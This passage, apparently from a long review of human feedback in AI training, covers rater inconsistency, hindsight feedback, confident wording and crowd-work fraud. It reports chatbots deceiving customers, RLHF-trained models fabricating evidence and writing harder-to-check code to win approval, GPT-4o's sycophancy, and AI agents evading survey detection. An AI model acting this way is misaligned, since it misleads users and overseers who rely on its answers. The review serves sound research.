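The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the requests equivalent. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

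This shows inconsistency only if the requests are equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two versions of each. Two similar requests may therefore be versions written to differ in harm. On average, raters scored one reactor request 15 points higher than the other. The wording may have swayed them, or they may have noticed a difference that the researchers dismissed. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own wording survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests from PluriHarms.

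### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judged content less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. If so, inconsistency would be a systematic error rather than a random one. For this analysis, however, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

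$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

The random set has as many requests as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests, which the researchers take as a sign that the rater has weak preferences or none.

But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm, and a careful rater should score them differently. Suppose that two raters score five requests on one theme and five harmless requests on other subjects, and that both would give exactly the same scores if asked again:

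| | Scores within the theme | Other scores | Mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10 each | 50 | 0 |
| Rater B | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10 each | 30 | 1.13 |

Rater B appears less consistent and more lenient only because B treats mild requests differently from serious ones. B's scoring is perfectly stable, so the reported link between inconsistency and leniency could arise even if no rater contradicts themselves.

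The researchers then tested how much the choice of raters affects each verdict. They repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of verdicts, which seems to be the sum of the two (28 of 150). They also report that filtering shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but this is the difference between the two halves' means, and dropping one half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

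Some verdicts would change with any smaller group of raters, and there is no comparison with a random half of the raters. PluriHarms also contains many borderline requests, where swapping one or two raters can reverse the majority.

Raters' age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio. Differences between themes explained about half of the ratio's variance, while differences between raters explained only about a tenth. This would be expected if the ratio largely reflects the mix of requests in each theme. On this evidence, a developer could not find consistent raters by selecting for personal traits.

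### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people repeat their choices. Prolific participants compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

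With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could be from about 57% to 77%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The 68% figure also counts a switch to "about the same" as a change, so not every change was a reversal.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on a moral question, repeatedly asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed all the attention checks. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

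The two results are closer than they look, because someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

Some people in the kidney study came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. A person who settled on a simpler rule may have changed their mind rather than answered noisily, in which case their later answers are the better guide to what they want.

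Raters are more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two chatbot replies were, then judged some pairs again in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point on the five-point scale, although one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

These raters agreed much less with each other, particularly about similarity of meaning, where their agreement was 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters can be consistent while understanding a question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both will give the same answers when asked again. Repeating a question therefore tests reliability but cannot detect this threat to validity.

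### Inattention and better noise models

Inattention does not seem to explain every changed score. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and answer clear questions consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. The kidney study supports this. Its participants had passed every check, and those who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, even after accounting for how difficult they found the choice. If rushing were the cause, slower participants would have been more consistent. Inattention is still the most likely explanation for some of the PRISM cases, including the reply that only repeated the user's words.

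A more technical objection is that statistical models can already account for the problem by estimating how erratic each rater is and how difficult each question is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such models treat a missing preference as a noisy one, although the two need different remedies. They add that inconsistency tends towards leniency, which standard noise models handle badly. This second point is weak because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

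The first point is stronger, and the 68% result shows why. Ignoring ties, two different groups of raters would produce it. In one, people have a preference about every pair and express it correctly 80% of the time. In the other, they have a firm preference about 36% of pairs and choose at random for the rest. Collecting more answers would reveal the first group's preference for every pair, but the second group has no preference to reveal for 64% of pairs.

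A third answer does not help distinguish the groups, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. The groups first differ with four answers, which would split two against two for 15% of pairs in the first group and 24% in the second. A flexible enough noise model could represent either group, but determining which one fits would require several answers from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because in more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates an output more than once.

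### What unstable answers do to a reward model

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they call it an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the choices that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers to test how much wrong answers damage a reward model. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% for a small model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected replies. A developer who checked only accuracy could miss that the gap had shrunk.

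Reversing the closest 30% of choices did far more harm than reversing the clearest 30%. This matters because people change their minds most often about close calls. However, Wu reversed every choice in each group, whereas a rater who guesses at random would reverse only about half.

Wu also had 50 Prolific workers choose between replies and then explain some of their choices. In four of 20 trials, the page showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to object 91% of the time. This suggests that people remember little about such choices, but it does not show that they would choose differently if asked again.

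Discarding unstable answers has risks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* drops the "slightly better" choices, and its reward model correctly predicts 72.8% of the rest, which are easier to predict. The model learns nothing directly from close choices. In the kidney study, models made more errors when predicting people who gave unstable answers. Removing these people will raise measured accuracy even if the reward is no closer to what the whole group wants.

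Repeating a few questions is a cheap way to measure how inconsistent raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about robot behaviour, has every participant repeat the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios. Twenty repeats can identify only very inconsistent raters, since someone who gives the same answer 68% of the time could easily match anywhere from 50% to 85% of their earlier answers.

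Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend letting raters say that they are unsure, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors could.

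## Raters who approve of answers that turn out badly

Raters with settled opinions can still be consistently wrong if they can't see whether an answer is right or what will follow from it. Such raters may be honest and attentive, like the people who mistakenly thought a robot hand was grasping an object. A customer may be pleased with a chatbot's shopping advice but unhappy with the product when it arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a customer's satisfaction can differ from the actual benefit, and trained chatbots on feedback from evaluators who knew the outcome.

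### A cheap television

Liang and colleagues simulated consultations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping consultations, a customer has one requirement, such as a television that can play 3D films, and chooses among three products. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask.

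The measure of success is the true utility of the customer's decision:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In one conversation, the customer needed 3D films and wanted the lowest price. Televisions A and B could play them, but C's 3D support was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback replied that all three could play 3D films and that C was the cheapest, so the customer bought C. If C cannot play them, the possible decisions have these values:

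| Decision | Price | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A | $1,807 | 1,475 / 1,807 = 0.82 |
| Buy B | $1,475 | 1 |
| Buy C | $953 | −1 |
| Buy nothing | – | 0 |

At the end of the conversation, the customer believed that C was suitable and cost $522 less than B, so a high rating would have been sincere. But even buying nothing would have been better than buying C. A chatbot trained with knowledge of outcomes replied that C's 3D support was unspecified, and the customer bought B.

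### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

To produce training data, a large language model played the customers and chose the better of two consultations, either immediately after deciding what to buy or after also learning whether the product met the requirement. Each version supplied 10,000 comparisons.

The table shows the results in the shop for a small chatbot trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Both measures run from −1 to 1:

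| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement. The problem occurred with DPO as well as PPO. DPO trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with immediate feedback it led to a satisfaction of 0.95 and a utility of −0.51.

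Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 Prolific participants, who had no part in the training. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable and could return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
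|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a participant's first rating had no detectable relationship with the utility of their decision.

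The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants spent no money of their own and had unusually clear requirements. Because the training feedback came from a language model, the results are stronger evidence that people cannot rate such advice reliably than that training on a real crowd would produce equally bad advice. Liang and colleagues found that the model's choice matched the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true match rate as low as 69%.

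### How simulated hindsight changes the reward

A customer who rates a purchase before it arrives has to estimate its value from what they believe about the product. The chatbot has just influenced that belief. With hindsight, the estimate comes from a world model, a model that predicts what will happen after the customer's decision. In simplified notation, the two values are

$$V_{\text{before}}=\sum_s b(s)\,U(s),\qquad V_{\text{after}}=\sum_s w(s)\,U(s)$$

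where s is a possible state of the product, b(s) is the probability the customer gives it after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability the world model gives it.

Suppose the customer is considering television C. If the chatbot replies that 3D support is unspecified, the customer might think there is an even chance that C has it. Buying C then seems worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. A false assurance that raises the customer's confidence to 90% makes the same purchase seem worth 0.8. If the world model includes the fact that C cannot play 3D films, the purchase has a value of −1 after either reply. The chatbot can then gain by leading the customer to B, but no longer by making C sound better.

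This works only if the world model's prediction does not depend on the chatbot's claims. If so, mistakes in the world model don't reward the chatbot for deceiving the customer, although they can still reward bad recommendations. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the small model underlying the chatbot, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

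The simulation also has to run for long enough. If the evaluator sees N steps after the conversation, the unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If these differ by 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 after 50 steps. Whether a product has a feature is clear on delivery, but the consequences of choosing a course could take years to appear and be much harder to simulate.

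Hindsight can also leave out something the customer needed to know. In another conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight replied that only model A, at $950, met the requirement. Model B also had adjustable racks and cost $770. The customer bought A and found it suitable, but the outcome didn't reveal that they had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tested a version that revealed all the information, which would have exposed the omission, but real customers rarely learn that much.

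### Confident wording

A confident tone can hide errors even from raters who are looking for them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited Prolific workers with perfect approval records and asked them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The answers came from language models with hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as "authoritatively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves, or about 60 per style. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares in which each group found factual errors:

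| Style of answer | Prolific workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error they reported was real, the workers caught only about a tenth of the errors in confident answers, compared with a fifth in ordinary answers and just over half in cautious ones. The researchers' samples were small, and they acknowledge that the samples were not strictly unbiased. But sample size alone can't explain the gap of 22 percentage points between the error rates the two groups reported for confident answers.

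Inattention does not explain it well either. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question, which they rated below the relevant answer more than 97% of the time. The workers also reported more factual errors in these answers, although being off topic does not make a statement false. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how they judged accuracy.

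When other workers rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. Quality and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68, so a reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward a confident tone. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

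### Three minutes to judge an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimising for approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. People judged answers from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

In one task, the model answered a question about a passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and would take about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

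These people did not supply the training reward. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used either a general reward model trained on chatbot users' comparisons or a task-specific one trained on earlier judgements of answers and arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Correctness barely improved in any version, while approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points:

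| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters became less accurate than a coin toss. They tried at least as hard, using the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and taking slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

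The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clearer structure made the mistake easier to find.

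This looks like overoptimisation that misleads people as well as the reward model. However, the question-answering experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received no passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward could reflect only how good an argument sounded.

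Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy improved only slightly, but it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the task-specific reward. They found that the program had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but did not rerun that experiment.

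Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead, but better evidence of what can happen when the source of the reward cannot check an answer. The reward models did not have the passages, and the models trained with them produced arguments that persuaded people who had the passages but little time to read them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness directly, the trained models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less.

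### Thumbs up for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved the model's memory and newer data.

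Results from OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update used as a reward. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the trial whether or not its advice was good. The testers' impressions were more useful because they did not depend on those ratings. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

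In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This resembles hindsight feedback and has the same weakness, since users can revise their opinion only if they discover that the advice was bad. The customer with the $950 dishwasher might remain satisfied for years.

### More time and more expertise

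Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so they could not measure how much extra time would help. The correct answers to their reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, which suggests that people can answer such questions given enough time. But working together may also have helped them.

Paying raters per task can limit the time they spend on each one, even without a deadline. Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.60 to check a pair of answers. The workers typically made over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes on each pair. The researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors in the ordinary answers as the workers did. But the researchers were also more motivated and probably knew more about how language models go wrong, so the difference cannot be attributed to time alone.

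Wen and colleagues' raters misjudged answers even though all of them had experience with the kind of task they judged. Specialists can also differ greatly from each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The top-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. Three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often but raised more significant issues. They matched or exceeded the lowest-rated human reviewers on every measure. An AI critic might therefore point a rater to important problems, but the rater would still need to recognise which criticisms were wrong.

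### Showing raters the evidence

Raters benefit when someone finds the relevant evidence for them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Prolific participants, who could search the web, to check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker.

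People were still useful where the AI was unsure. Its confidence was the share of its repeated attempts that reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

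Jain and colleagues then gave raters different kinds of AI assistance. Showing them search results and selected quotations, without the AI's verdict, raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, a substantial gain given that people judged only about 15% of the sentences. When raters saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on the AI too much.

As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards the AI's verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore overestimate how much it will help experienced ones.

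### Showing raters the AI's answer

In a larger test from October 2026, AI assistance made human raters worse at correcting AI errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 Prolific raters on 3,957 questions about facts, bias, deception and unsafe actions. Some raters saw up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. For others, the AI split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Three raters voted on each question:

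| Assistance | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task split into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The AI that supplied the possible answers was wrong on its own about 35% of the time. Raters could have corrected it on 12.7% of all questions without assistance, but on only about 7% with assistance. This loss did not show up in the overall figures because assisted raters became more accurate where the AI was right.

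Offering alternatives did little to stop raters from following a wrong answer. On questions about whether a model was lying, when the AI's top answer was wrong but its list included the right one, only 11% of raters who chose from the list chose correctly. Splitting the task into parts did not guarantee independent work either. On a set of questions about culture, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

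The effects varied widely by task. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias, but the list of answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. Neither assistant could search the web. The comparisons are observational, so factors other than the assistance may have caused some of the differences.

Raters and AI often made different mistakes, so combining their separate judgements could in principle help. Choosing the right source every time would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%. But the automatic methods that Shi and colleagues tested were not reliable enough at determining when to use the raters' judgements. Even the best rule for each combination of task and method was, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using whichever source was better overall. Jain and colleagues' system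 had succeeded because people did better than the AI on questions where the AI had low confidence.

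## Careless, dishonest and automated raters, and methods for weighting them

Some raters click at random, pretend to be someone else, or submit a chatbot's response instead of judging the answers themselves. How often this happens depends heavily on the platform. In mid-2025, one survey found signs of chatbot use among 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Algorithms can estimate from the ratings alone which raters deserve more weight, and they handle random clicking well. They do much worse when raters share a mistake, and the ratings alone may not be enough to distinguish a saboteur from someone who sincerely disagrees with the majority.

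### How often a chatbot supplies the answer

Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the text summaries they submitted. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate at about 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. But summaries from workers who had received the request contained fewer essential keywords.

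Chatbots are unusually well suited to summarising, so three studies from 2026 looked at other tasks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete surveys on their own. Their best tests included checking typing rhythm and hiding instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these tests.

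Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly. They matched these histories to 712,930 submissions, so they did not have to infer chatbot use from indirect signs.

| What the researchers counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with signs of chatbot use (Xu and Malkin) | 8% | 83.7% |
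| Participants who failed a test for AI agents (Zhang and colleagues) | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Submissions with ChatGPT assistance (Sehgal and colleagues) | 1.0% | – |

The Prolific rate in the second row is statistically indistinguishable from the 2.4% among people tested in person. Cruder signs give much higher figures. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but people also copy text for innocent reasons.

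Screening by past approval did little to protect requesters. On both platforms, Xu and Malkin admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help. These included all 60 submissions that had a recorded payment decision and visible instructions banning AI.

Their 1% is reassuring for surveys, but less so for reward data. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats that raters use to judge AI, and Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A few such people hardly matter in a survey of thousands, but InstructGPT had only about 40 raters, so one such rater could have affected a fortieth of its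 data or more. The true rate could also be higher, because most of the 408 workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not see.

Carelessness may be a bigger threat than chatbots when the task is to click on the better answer. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected chatbot users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 91% of other participants, even though current chatbots all answered it correctly. The researchers suspect that the first group used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

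Blocking one kind of cheating can encourage another. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for a new group on Mechanical Turk, suspected chatbot use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses contained irrelevant answers or a bare "yes" or "no".

### Automated respondents and organised fraud

Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to OODA Loop's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger and treat different risks as one. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no such ties, also see no existential threat at present.

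For now, cost may be a better defence against automated raters than detection. Zhang and colleagues challenged an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent that could pass them. The finished agent was never caught, but it needed 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. Rating work for AI companies pays much more. The agent's running cost of about $17 an hour is roughly half of what the average AI trainer reportedly earns, so such an agent could already be profitable there if it got past the vendor's interview and time tracking.

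Many apparent bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey fraud, with Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale. Some buyers live in other countries and speak little English. In Xu and Malkin's main comparison, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Such addresses may mean that the participants were working together.

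### Spam and missing expertise in commercial rating

Survey platforms are a poor guide to the vendors that supply most commercial ratings. Public evidence about these vendors comes mainly from leaked documents and workers' accounts. In June 2025, the magazine Inc. reported that Scale AI had struggled to keep spam out of a project for Google's Gemini models. According to internal documents, unqualified contributors had submitted nonsense and chatbot-written text. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before any data reached a customer.

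In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors who rated Gemini's answers through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could no longer skip questions that required specialist knowledge. New instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. If so, mistaken ratings would distort Google's evaluation of the model rather than the model's reward. The notes could limit this distortion, but only if someone uses them to give those ratings less weight. A spam filter would not help, because the contractors are honestly following their instructions.

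### What a majority can fix

If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that the majority is right is

$$10\,(0.7^3)(0.3^2)+5\,(0.7^4)(0.3)+0.7^5\approx 0.84$$

If the same 30% of questions mislead all five, it stays at 70%.

Raters who click at random make the majority vote less accurate. If two of the five raters do this, the majority is right 72% of the time. Removing those two would raise this to 78%, so it's worth identifying them.

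Raters who use chatbots can do more damage than raters who click at random, because their errors are systematic. If three of five raters paste in the same chatbot's answer, that answer wins every majority vote. This would be a risk even if the chatbot were as accurate as a person. Xu and Malkin found that the written answers of suspected chatbot users were more alike in meaning than other people's, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35.

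### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

How often raters agree with each other is evidence of how accurate they are, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo compare pairs of clips and choose the right clip 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Ada and Ben agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of pairs. Ada and Cleo agree on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 54%.

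A researcher who knows only these three percentages can work backwards. Let c be a rater's accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so c = 2p − 1 for someone who is right with probability p. Rescaling the agreement between two raters in the same way gives the product of their values of c. For Ada and Ben, this is 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32. The other two products are 0.16 and 0.08, so

$$c_{\text{Ada}}^2=\frac{0.32\times 0.16}{0.08}=0.64$$

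and c is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Three raters who were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as Ada, Ben and Cleo do. The researcher cannot rule this out from the answers alone, and so has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.

The estimates also assume that raters make errors independently, and they can be badly wrong when this assumption fails. If Ben and Cleo both paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, they will agree on everything, and each will agree with Ada 58% of the time. The same calculation will then put Ben's and Cleo's accuracy at 100% and Ada's at 58%, even though Ada is the most accurate of the three.

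### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a procedure that works with any number of raters and answer options, and lets different people answer different questions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to comparisons of chatbot replies.

The procedure usually starts from the votes, treating the share for each option as the probability that it is right. It then compares each rater's answers with these provisional truths and fills in a confusion matrix C. The entry C_tk is the probability that the rater answers k when the right answer is t. The next step is to recalculate the probability γ of each possible right answer t to question i, giving each vote the weight that the rater's matrix implies:

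$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

Here y_ij is rater j's answer, and π_t is how often t is the right answer overall. The new probabilities are used to recompute the confusion matrices, and the two steps alternate until the estimates converge.

Suppose Ada picks the left clip while Ben and Cleo pick the right one. If both clips were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds in favour of the left clip are now 9 × (3/7) × (2/3), or about 2.6 to 1. The left clip therefore has a 72% chance of being better, although it lost the vote. A rater who always clicks left has no influence, because that click is equally likely whichever clip is better.

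Huang and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters who could choose either reply or a tie. They scored each rater by averaging the probabilities of a correct answer in the rater's confusion matrix. The mean score was 0.65, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most scores below 0.4 belonged to raters who had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a developer who removed the lowest scorers would often remove newcomers.

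The model gives each rater one confusion matrix for easy and hard questions alike, although the researchers suggest that the scores allow for the difficulty of each person's questions. Even attentive raters change their minds on close calls, so a careful person who happens to get many of them can look unreliable.

The researchers then trained two language models on the revised preferences, giving less weight to comparisons on which the more reliable raters disagreed. Results generally improved. With DPO, the first model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but the second's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

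### Crowd-PrefRL

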